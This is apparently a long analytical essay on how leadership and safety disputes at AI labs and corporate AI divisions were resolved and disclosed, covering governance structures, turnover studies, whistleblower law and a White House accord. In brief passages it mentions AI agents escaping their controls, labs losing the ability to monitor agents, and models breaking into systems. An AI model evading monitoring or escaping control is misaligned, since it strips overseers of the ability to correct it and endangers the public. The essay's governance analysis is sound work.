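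In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its AI principles, along with a promise not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms. Hassabis defended the revision in a blog post he co-wrote. In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

The agreement does restrict domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google points to these restrictions. OpenAI, Microsoft and several other companies signed similar agreements. A government can also reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its armed forces may carry out.

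Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the lab, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words". He later said that Google seemed to have no right to veto a particular use and little ability to see how the Pentagon was using its models. The second objection is stronger, because on a classified network Google would struggle to learn whether human oversight was appropriate, even if the contract defined "appropriate" precisely.

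More than 580 Google employees, including senior researchers at the lab, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Nolan places the letter after the deal. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* describes what is probably the same document as an April petition with roughly 600 signatures. The petition asked Google to avoid classified military work, which suggests that it came before the deal. If so, Google already knew how many of its employees objected when it signed the contract.

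Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at the lab for more than two years, resigned in June because of the deal. He had argued against it inside the company for months and tried to win Dean's support. In a July blog post, he wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. If he is right, either Google's leaders changed their minds or those managers did not control the decision. Turner could not find out which, and he could only put further pressure on the company by resigning and explaining why.

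None of this has been shown to affect Hassabis's position. Nolan calls the defense dispute separate from the frustration over leadership. Axios listed the resignations among Google's troubles when it covered the August changes, but did not report that the resignations caused the changes. Pichai and Hassabis did not mention military work in their memos. Hassabis had also publicly defended dropping the weapons pledge, so he was unlikely to give up his post over the consequences unless his views had changed.

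### The union and the autumn resignations

On 5 May 2026, employees in London asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the employees wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Recognition would have given the unions the right to negotiate for about 1,000 people, Fortune (2026) reported.

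Google refused voluntary recognition two weeks later and offered talks through a public mediation body. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", which leaves out the employees' main demands.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the union organizers, reported on 1 December that a vote covering 1,200 London employees was coming soon. The organizers want the right to refuse work on certain projects for ethical reasons. Google argues that the organizers can negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. How this disagreement is resolved may decide how much a union could achieve.

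Google's argument has some support in British law. When a union wins recognition through the compulsory procedure, the employer has to bargain with it over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which customers to serve. The employees could win the vote and still need Google's agreement to refuse military work. A recognized union could press for that agreement in other ways, including a lawful strike over pay or hours, and Google would find these researchers hard to replace. One union supporter told Steinhorn that the employees were not close to striking.

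That supporter was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had helped organize the union before she resigned. Her last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). Kirsch, who had resigned earlier the same month, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough to deploy AI safely in military and classified settings. Liguori said staff were afraid of retaliation and felt watched.

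Google replied that its policies forbid retaliation and that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Such policies do not disprove Liguori's statement about how some employees felt, but she did not show that Google had punished anyone.

She also made her employment contract public. It barred researchers from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for the rest of their lives, Steinhorn reported. Unlike the ban that OpenAI dropped from its exit papers in 2024, this clause was in the contract she signed to get the job, so she could not avoid it by refusing to sign anything when she left.

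According to Steinhorn, the company is considering changing the clause in existing contracts. If it does, an engineer who publicly broke her contract will have won a concession for all the lab's researchers, though not on the military work that made her leave. Google has also agreed to let another union, Prospect, organize about 7,000 of its British employees. The agreement does not cover DeepMind. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* expects a separate arrangement there.

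## How the conflicts ended, and what safety-minded leaders obtained

Only one of the conflicts so far went to a board vote, and no safety-minded leader obtained a concession that management could not later withdraw on its own. The first five rows of the table cover labs that were independent when the conflict began, and the other five cover AI divisions.

| Case | Who decided, and by what power | How long it took | What became of the leader | What the dispute was about | Binding concession |
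|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | Four of six directors, by board vote; the board reversed itself under pressure from staff and Microsoft | Five days | Returned as chief executive; three of the four directors left | Candor, treatment of executives, board oversight | An outside investigation, and no board seat for Altman until it ended |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Executives, who controlled his team's chips | Ten months from the promise of chips to his exit | Resigned, joined Anthropic | Computing power, priority of safety | None |
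| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Management, by dismissal | About a week after the phone checks | Fired | Contact with an outside researcher; in the researchers' view, their safety warnings | None so far |
| Barret Zoph, Thinking Machines, 2026 | Mira Murati, as chief executive, reportedly with the deciding board vote | Two days after he asked for more authority | Fired, joined OpenAI | Authority, performance, conduct | None |
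| xAI's co-founders, 2026 | Elon Musk, through founder control, before and after SpaceX bought the lab | Eight weeks for the last seven | All left | Mostly unknown; Musk said he was rebuilding the lab | None known |
| DeepMind's founders, 2015–2021 | Google's management, as owner | About six years | Demis Hassabis stayed in charge; Mustafa Suleyman moved to a policy job | An independent board | None; two term sheets came to nothing |
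| Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2020–2021 | Their superiors, by dismissal | About three months | Both out | A research paper, treatment of women and Black employees | None; Google changed some internal rules |
| John Giannandrea, Apple, 2025 | Tim Cook, by reassigning his teams | Eight months from losing Siri to the retirement notice | Adviser, then retired | Failed Siri features, spending on AI | None known |
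| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft, 2026 | Satya Nadella, by reassigning Copilot | Reportedly nine months of preparation | Kept his title and the models | Copilot's weak results; perhaps no dispute | None known |
| Demis Hassabis, Google, 2026 | Sundar Pichai, apparently with Hassabis's agreement | 14 months after his successor's promotion | Chairman, and Alphabet's chief scientist | Late Gemini models; perhaps no dispute | None known |

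### Do parent companies settle more quietly?

OpenAI's directors publicly fired Altman, the chief executive, while no parent company's board is known to have voted on any of the division cases. The common impression that independent labs have public crises is therefore right about boards, but it rests largely on one week at OpenAI, because Altman's dismissal is the only board vote among the independent labs. Leike, Zoph and the three researchers fired in 2026 also fell out with management publicly, but none of those disputes put a lab's survival in doubt. Several other safety leaders left OpenAI as politely as Giannandrea left Apple.

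Parent companies were quiet mainly about their reasons. Apple said nothing about Giannandrea's post for months, while Microsoft and Google published staff memos on the day they changed Suleyman's and Hassabis's jobs. In all three cases the company chose the wording and the leader accepted it. Gebru's case and xAI were exceptions. Gebru and Google argued in public within a day, and Musk broadcast his reorganization of xAI after the lab had become a division.

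What a leader could still lose by talking explains these cases better than who owned the group. Giannandrea had a stock grant due to vest, DeepMind's founders hoped for a deal, and Suleyman and Hassabis kept senior posts. Gebru, Leike and Korbak no longer had jobs to protect. A parent company has an advantage because it is large enough to offer an unwanted leader another title, a research budget or a year as an adviser. Small labs have fewer such posts, though OpenAI found one for Joshua Achiam.

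Two more exits from large companies support this explanation. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, followed the quiet pattern only until he left. Meta had him report to a newcomer, Alexandr Wang (The Decoder, *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*), and planned to partner with his startup (Bloomberg, *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025). He then publicly called the benchmark results for Meta's Llama 4 model misleading (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). Rohit Prasad's exit from Amazon fits better. Chief executive Andy Jassy announced it in a memo that put another executive, Peter DeSantis, in charge of the AI models (Goldman, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, 2025; GeekWire), and no public quarrel is known to have followed.

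### Different jobs, different disputes

Some of the difference between labs and divisions comes from their leaders' rank. Altman ran a company, while Hassabis, Giannandrea and Suleyman each ran part of one. The equivalent of Altman's dismissal would be Alphabet's board voting to remove Pichai, and nothing like that happened in any of the cases.

Leike and Gebru are a fairer comparison because each co-led a research team and answered to executives. At both companies, executives decided without a board vote, the dispute became public within days, and the leader left without getting what they had asked for. Having a parent company made little visible difference at that rank.

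The subject of a dispute also affects how public it becomes. Giannandrea, Suleyman and Hassabis all changed jobs while a product was late or unpopular, and a company can say that a product needs a new manager without accusing anybody. OpenAI's directors had to explain that they no longer trusted their chief executive, which is much harder to do without accusing him. If Cook had thought Giannandrea was lying to him, Apple's conflict might have been more public too.

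Ten cases are also too few for percentages to mean much, especially since Google and OpenAI account for three each and Suleyman appears in two.

### Who loses the job after bad results

In a larger-scale finance study, *Management turnover in subsidiaries of conglomerates versus stand-alone firms*, McNeil, Niehaus and Powers (2004) found that subsidiary managers lost their jobs after poor results more often than chief executives of independent firms did.

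In their 2003 working paper, McNeil, Niehaus and Powers compared 202 subsidiaries with 202 companies that had no parent, matching them as well as they could on year, size and industry. Half of each group had just fallen from above the industry's median operating return to the bottom quarter. The other half had stayed above the median. The starting years ran from 1987 to 1998, and the researchers checked who had left within three years.

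Among the poor performers, 62.4% of subsidiary managers had left, compared with 45.5% of chief executives. Among the good performers, the figures were 18.8% and 26.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. In a regression that controlled for age, company size and stock returns, a subsidiary manager's predicted chance of leaving rose from 34% to 51% when operating performance dropped from the median to the 25th percentile. A chief executive's rose only from 30% to 35%.

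To explain the gap, McNeil and colleagues use a simple model of the person or board with the power to fire. That decision-maker replaces the manager when

α × E(θ | y) < α × (μ − C) − P

E(θ | y) is the manager's expected quality, given the results y, and μ is the expected quality of a replacement. C is the company's loss from making the change, P is the decision-maker's personal loss from the firing, and α is the decision-maker's share of the company's gains. Directors are slower to fire because they tend to have a high P and a low α. Their P is high because they may be friends of the chief executive, need enough colleagues to agree, and can suffer if the attempt fails. Their α is low because their pay depends less on results than an executive's does.

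OpenAI's board fits only part of this model. Three of the four directors who removed Altman lost their seats, a personal loss of the kind P represents. But the independent directors held no equity, so their α was zero, and under the rule they would never fire anyone. They were acting for the nonprofit's mission, which the model doesn't include.

The study supports the modest conclusion that, in AI groups, a parent's chief executive can replace a failing division head more easily than a board can replace a chief executive. Giannandrea's fall after the Siri failure fits that conclusion. Turnover also followed results more closely when the subsidiary was in its parent's main line of business. If that holds for AI, the heads of AI divisions at Google and Microsoft became more likely to be replaced over poor results as AI became central to what the companies sell.

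It applies less well in other respects. Operating profit is a poor measure of a research lab that sells mainly to its own parent. The researchers did not count promotions or sideways moves as turnover, so they would probably have counted Suleyman as a manager who kept his job. They also did not measure publicity or look at disputes over safety.

According to MSUToday, Charles Hadlock and Edward Fee found that companies fire chief executives and other top executives at about the same rate, but that the other executives' exits have less to do with the stock price. This is compatible with the finding by McNeil's team, which used each unit's own results, because a company's stock price is a poor guide to how one division is doing.

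*Protecting Your Friends* (Hadlock, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, tracked division managers at 367 listed American companies from 2000 to 2015. Each year, 6.40% of managers who shared a school, a former employer or a social organization with the chief executive left, compared with 12.88% of the rest. Poor results made departure more likely only for managers without such a tie.

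In the same data, companies rarely admitted to pushing a manager out. Across 5,783 manager-years, Hadlock and colleagues found 17 departures that were openly forced or involved a demotion, but 613 in which the manager left and did not quickly reappear in a senior job elsewhere. They think most of those 613 exits were bad outcomes for the manager, so it is unlikely that all were voluntary. Giannandrea's retirement was therefore an ordinary way for a division head to leave, and the table probably misses many conflicts inside parent companies because outsiders never learned of them.

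### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, an independent lab, has tried to give outsiders lasting power over the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five members who have no financial stake in the company and who choose some of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the plan as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would over time gain the power to elect a majority of the board.

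When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted four of the seven seats for the trust in early October 2026, but one of the four was vacant. The trust's appointees were therefore only three of the six sitting directors. The others were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and an investors' director. The chief executive breaks ties, so if the board had split evenly on a motion to dismiss Amodei, he might have had the casting vote, unless rules on conflicts of interest stopped him.

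On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a planned public share sale. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. It would need directors willing to do so.

The founders also keep a great deal of power. A company owned by seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use that share, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore decide. Dario Amodei needs three of his co-founders to agree with him, so he does not have the kind of control that Musk has at SpaceX.

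Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic now has a formal procedure for something like what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when a popular chief executive and his staff defeated a majority of the board. The trust's directors could dismiss Amodei, but the decision would last only if enough founders or employees accepted it.

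Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the backgrounds of its known members give this view some support. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The board has a separate safety and risk committee of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* People with these backgrounds may be good at questioning managers, but they would depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical risks.

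No leadership conflict at Anthropic appears to have become public, and all seven co-founders named in the filing still belong to the founders' voting company. xAI, by contrast, lost all eleven of Musk's co-founders in about three years. Anthropic's record could mean that its leaders agree on the important questions or that they keep their arguments private. Reuters put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so the founders also have a good financial reason to stay. The trust has not yet been tested in a conflict. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put more pressure on the company's governance.

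### Which kinds of leverage worked

Threatening to leave achieved more than anything else, but it fully worked only once, when a mass threat by OpenAI's staff put Altman back in his job. He still had it almost three years later. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, while DeepMind's founders had no comparable offer and never got a deal. Gebru and Zoph had little backing when they raised the possibility of leaving, and their employers ended the argument by removing them. OpenAI's staff acted on behalf of a chief executive and against directors whose duty was to the mission, so their success was not a victory for safety-minded leaders.

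A board vote removed Altman immediately, but only for those five days. Narrower uses of board power seem to have lasted longer. Altman stayed off the board for about four months, and OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models without resistance, according to its chair. Delaying one model loses a company some time and money, while removing Altman threatened the value of everyone's shares. A board may therefore be more useful for delaying a release than for changing who is in charge.

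Public complaints led mostly to better treatment of employees. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause within days, Google changed its exit and research review procedures within three months, and DeepMind is reportedly considering a change to its lifelong ban on criticism. These concessions required little of the companies. Fixing what Leike complained about would have required much more, and although Altman publicly agreed with him, OpenAI closed his team.

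The Project Maven protests led Google to pledge not to build weapons, and the pledge lasted almost seven years. Later campaigns did not stop Google's agreement with the Pentagon. Competitors signed similar agreements, so Google would probably have lost business to them if it had refused. The employees who objected in an open letter also did not threaten to resign together, as OpenAI's staff had in 2023. A recognized union in London could make a joint threat easier to organize.

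Personal access to the chief executive seems to protect leaders better than it protects their policies. In Hadlock's study, division managers with ties to the chief executive left about half as often as the others, though a shared school or employer doesn't necessarily mean trust. Hassabis had access to Pichai and ended up with two senior titles, and Suleyman still reports to Nadella, but neither man is known to have won a binding limit on a product this way. Private advice may have achieved more than outsiders can see, but it works only while the chief executive wants to hear it. Giannandrea lost control of Siri after seven years of reporting directly to Cook.

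Written promises achieved little when only people who worked for the company that made them could enforce them. This was true of DeepMind's safety board and apparently of the computing power that OpenAI promised to Superalignment. By contrast, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce OpenAI's 2025 agreements with their states. OpenAI met one of their deadlines early by appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board. But the attorneys general obtained these terms 17 months after Leike resigned, and the terms would not have given his team more computing power.

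## What outsiders learned, and what they could compel

Outsiders usually heard within days that an AI leader had left, but often waited months or years to learn what the dispute was about.

| Case | When the conflict began | When outsiders first heard | Through what channel | Fuller reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Autumn 2023, though Sutskever had considered his removal for at least a year | 17 November 2023 | Company notice | Toner's account in May 2024; testimony from November 2025 |
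| Leike, OpenAI | Unclear; some time before May 2024 | 14 May 2024 | His own announcement | His posts three days later |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | Unclear; phone checks about a week before the firings | Early October 2026 | Press reports and the researchers' statements | Both sides within days, still disputed |
| Zoph, Thinking Machines | Summer 2025, according to unnamed sources | 14 January 2026 | Murati's post | Later press reports, still disputed |
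| xAI's last seven co-founders | Unknown | February and March 2026 | Farewell posts, press reports and Musk's broadcast | Mostly still unknown |
| DeepMind's founders | 2015 | May 2021, for the failure of the talks | Leak | Mallaby's book in 2026 |
| Gebru and Mitchell, Google | November 2020 | December 2020 | Gebru's post | Emails within days; Simonite's article in 2021 |
| Giannandrea, Apple | 2023 at the latest, over spending | March 2025 | Leak | Press reports; none from Apple |
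| Suleyman, Microsoft | Perhaps no conflict; preparation from about mid-2025 | 17 March 2026 | Published memos | The company's version only |
| Hassabis, Google | Perhaps no conflict; handover from about mid-2025 | 5 August 2026 | Published memos | Leaks the same month |

The two conflicts that outsiders first learned of only through leaks, DeepMind's and Giannandrea's, were both in AI divisions. In each case the leader kept a post for months or years during the dispute, so the company had no departure to announce.

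### Quick news and late reasons

OpenAI told the public about Altman's removal within about an hour. Toner gave her account six months later, Sutskever was deposed after nearly two years, and the main witnesses did not testify before a jury until May 2026. The employees and investors who took sides during those five days in November 2023 had little information beyond the board's statement that Altman had not been candid.

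DeepMind's talks with Google took much longer to become public. They began in 2015, and in 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* revealed part of the background, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the companies signed the agreement the year before Google bought DeepMind, and it prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. All three founders were rumored to be on the ethics board that would control any AGI.

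By 2019, DeepMind's leaders had spent about four years seeking a stronger arrangement than this board. 9to5Google doesn't mention these talks, and the magazine's source, a person familiar with the sale, described the board as strong legal protection for DeepMind. Readers that year could therefore have concluded that the question of control was settled.

The Wall Street Journal reported the failure of the talks on 21 May 2021, a few weeks after Hassabis told his staff. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a passage that describes the end of the negotiations as previously unreported. The $5 billion plan to leave became widely known only with Mallaby's book, 11 years after the talks began. By then no legislator, shareholder or researcher could influence Google's decision.

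Even when a company announces a leader's new post promptly, outsiders may not learn when authority changed hands. Hassabis had handed over much of his job long before Google announced his new post, and the lab's employees were unsure whether the company had promoted or demoted him. One engineer told Fortune that some of them wondered whether his role as chairman would end with him leaving the company.

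### What a lawsuit can open

In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial. This process, called discovery, applies to both independent labs and parent companies. Musk's case against OpenAI produced testimony from Microsoft's chief executive and former OpenAI directors.

Discovery depends on someone having a legal claim, enough money to pursue it and a reason not to settle. Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed a federal case that August. He claimed that OpenAI had broken its founding promises after he gave it $44 million. Altman's dismissal was only part of the evidence, and the judge excluded the question of whether AI threatens human existence. If Musk had settled in 2024, the public might never have seen Sutskever's deposition.

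No comparable case revealed details of the conflicts at Google. DeepMind's founders had only term sheets, which would have been a weak basis for a claim. Gebru and Mitchell might have had claims over how they lost their jobs, and Google had stopped requiring private arbitration for such disputes in 2019. There are no reports that either sued. At Thinking Machines, Zoph called the allegations against him defamatory. A defamation suit would let both sides demand private messages, which gives both a good reason to avoid one.

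Shareholders can sometimes get documents without a full lawsuit. Alphabet is incorporated in Delaware, where a shareholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect board minutes and certain other records. This is a poor way to learn about a division, because an executive can reassign an AI leader without a board vote and the minutes may not mention it.

### State officials, Congress and the FTC

Attorneys general can question OpenAI about its governance because a charity controls it, and they used that power to negotiate the conditions of its 2025 restructuring. Their power to supervise charities does not extend to Google, Apple, Microsoft, SpaceX or Thinking Machines, which no charity controls. But California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack reportedly relies on other laws that a state could also use against a parent company. If that suit proceeds, discovery may show what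 OpenAI's safety staff had told management before the attack.

Any listed company must make securities filings, but Form 8-K rarely requires one to explain why its AI chief left. A registration statement for a share sale can reveal more about who holds the votes, as Anthropic's and SpaceX's did, because investors need to know who will control the company.

Companies can decline to answer letters from members of Congress. The nine members who wrote to Pichai about Gebru in December 2020 put their questions on the public record but could not make him publish Google's review. Five senators led by Brian Schatz got more of a response when they wrote to Altman in July 2024. They asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would honor its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety. Jason Kwon, then its chief strategy officer, replied that the promise had always covered safety work across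 the company, not just one team. OpenAI made the promise when it announced Superalignment, so his answer is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, but it gave outsiders the company's interpretation in writing.

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. A subpoena usually needs the support of the committee's chair or majority, so individual members who care about a dispute often cannot get one.

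The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to answer questions without first suing them. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the inquiry had been under way for weeks and began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC has not published any findings.

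The FTC's powers cover both independent labs and parent companies. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their AI partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The FTC can obtain a lot of information this way, but most of what companies send it stays confidential. It has no general authority over who runs an AI lab. If it asked whether a company had misled customers about safety, the company's response might include emails from a dismissed safety leader, but the public would see them only if the FTC put them in a report or a court case.

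### Whistleblower rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It applies regardless of who owns the company, so it can cover a corporate division as well as an independent lab.

Its whistleblower rules protect employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such employees, or bind them by contract to silence, for reporting either of two things:

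- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping to make weapons such as biological ones, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.
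- The company has broken SB 53 itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report that executives skipped a check the company had promised.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report. It can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers.

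Developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

That last rule addresses a weakness of OpenAI's board in 2023, which relied on the chief executive to tell it what safety checks the company had done. Under SB 53, a complaint that he had evaded a required check should reach the directors without going through him. The rule would not cover the broader accusation that he set executives against one another.

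SB 53's requirement that reports reach the developer's directors may work less well in a group of companies such as Alphabet. If a subsidiary such as DeepMind Technologies counts as the developer, its directors might get the reports while Alphabet's board does not. SB 53's protections for researchers are part of California employment law, so it is also doubtful that they cover someone in London.

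The cases of Korbak, Wang and Balesni help show where the law's protection ends. Sharing technical details with an outside researcher would not count as a protected report, even if the researcher worked on safety. Korbak's internal warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents might count if he had reason to think they described a catastrophic risk and gave them to someone on the list. He would then have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. If he succeeded, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons.

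SB 53 would probably not have protected Gebru. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover bias or energy use, and her job was not to manage critical safety incidents. Leike's complaint about a lack of chips would also be hard to bring under the law unless he could connect it to a specific danger or a broken promise in a published framework. California's older whistleblower law protects more employees, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

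The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, job applicants and people who have left. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The act applies to companies that put models on the European market, whether or not they have a parent company. An employee who works outside the EU may struggle to enforce the directive's protection, however.

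People can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Companies with 50 or more workers generally need an internal channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, but they don't have to pass reports to the board. The directive protects reports of legal breaches, so a researcher who thinks a lawful product is too dangerous may have no claim to protection.

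Britain has left the EU, so most of DeepMind's London staff depend on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act protects workers who report, among other things, a danger to someone's health or safety, and it voids any contract term that would stop a protected report. DeepMind's lifelong ban on negative opinions therefore could not lawfully prevent an employee from making such a report. But an opinion about military contracts is not automatically a protected report, and a researcher who reads the clause may not know which statements the Act protects.

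### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Microsoft, Apple and Thinking Machines did not sign, though the accord calls on every company that trains and deploys frontier models to take the same steps.

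Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. First, internal controls monitor what models can do, whether they are aligned, and whether they break into computer systems. A separate internal team checks that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

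The committee would give directors a source of information besides the chief executive. This would be a bigger change for a parent company than for OpenAI, whose Foundation already has a safety committee. At Alphabet, independent directors would get regular reports on Google DeepMind from people other than Pichai and Kavukcuoglu. At SpaceX, Musk has enough votes to choose most of the board, so a committee's members could be independent of management and still owe him their seats.

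According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the accord does not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, or to tell the committee when management closes a safety team or dismisses its head. A safety leader who lost an argument might reach the directors through these reports but would have no right to a hearing.

Trump called the accord morally binding. The one-page document creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, which relays an article by India Narrative. But Arnold & Porter warns that a company that signs the accord and then ignores it could face claims of deceptive practices from regulators or private parties. A listed company could also face SEC action if its departure from the commitment amounted to a material misrepresentation. The firm adds that voluntary standards can end up in contracts, insurance policies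 and later laws, and that the accord itself says it may make sense to codify these steps over time.

The administration's AI task force has since met the six companies and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. How much the audits achieve will depend on who pays the auditor, who can replace it and which systems it can examine.

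### The case for confidentiality

More disclosure would not always be fairer. After Murati fired Zoph, newspapers described his relationship with a junior colleague and unproven claims about his conduct. He could reply publicly, but the colleague had not chosen the publicity and gained nothing from it. A company that had to explain every dismissal would often have to publish untested accusations or reveal an illness or a family problem.

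Confidentiality also helps people speak honestly inside a company. A researcher may be more willing to warn that a model could be dangerous, or admit that a safety test went badly, if the first draft will not appear in the press. If Sutskever had expected the public to read his memo about Altman within a week, he might have checked his claims more carefully, but Murati might also have refused to give him the screenshots. Whistleblower rules depend on secrecy for the same reason. SB 53 lets employees report anonymously, and the EU directive requires companies to protect whistleblowers' identities.

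Some technical information should stay private too. A detailed account of how an AI agent escaped its controls could help someone repeat it, and a description of how a lab builds its models could help a competitor with weaker safety practices. OpenAI could therefore have had a good reason to restrict what its researchers told outsiders, even if firing those three was wrong.

Public fights can also do damage that has little to do with the original complaint. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees spent five days deciding whether to leave, and customers wondered whether its products would keep working. Once a dispute is public, people tend to defend the side they have chosen, which makes it harder to concede a point.

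These are good arguments against publishing everything, but much weaker arguments against telling independent directors or a regulator. A board committee can read an accusation, hear the accused person's reply and keep both confidential. A company can also tell the public that it has replaced its head of safety, and who can now delay a model, without revealing anything about the former head's health or private life. Apple could have announced in March 2025 that Rockwell was taking over Siri without explaining what Cook thought of Giannandrea.

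Secrecy is also harder to justify when the people accused decide what stays secret. Google withheld its review of Gebru's exit, and OpenAI withheld WilmerHale's full report. Both companies could cite the privacy of witnesses, but both also avoided embarrassment. An outsider who could read the full documents and remove the names could tell how much of the secrecy protected employees and how much protected their managers.
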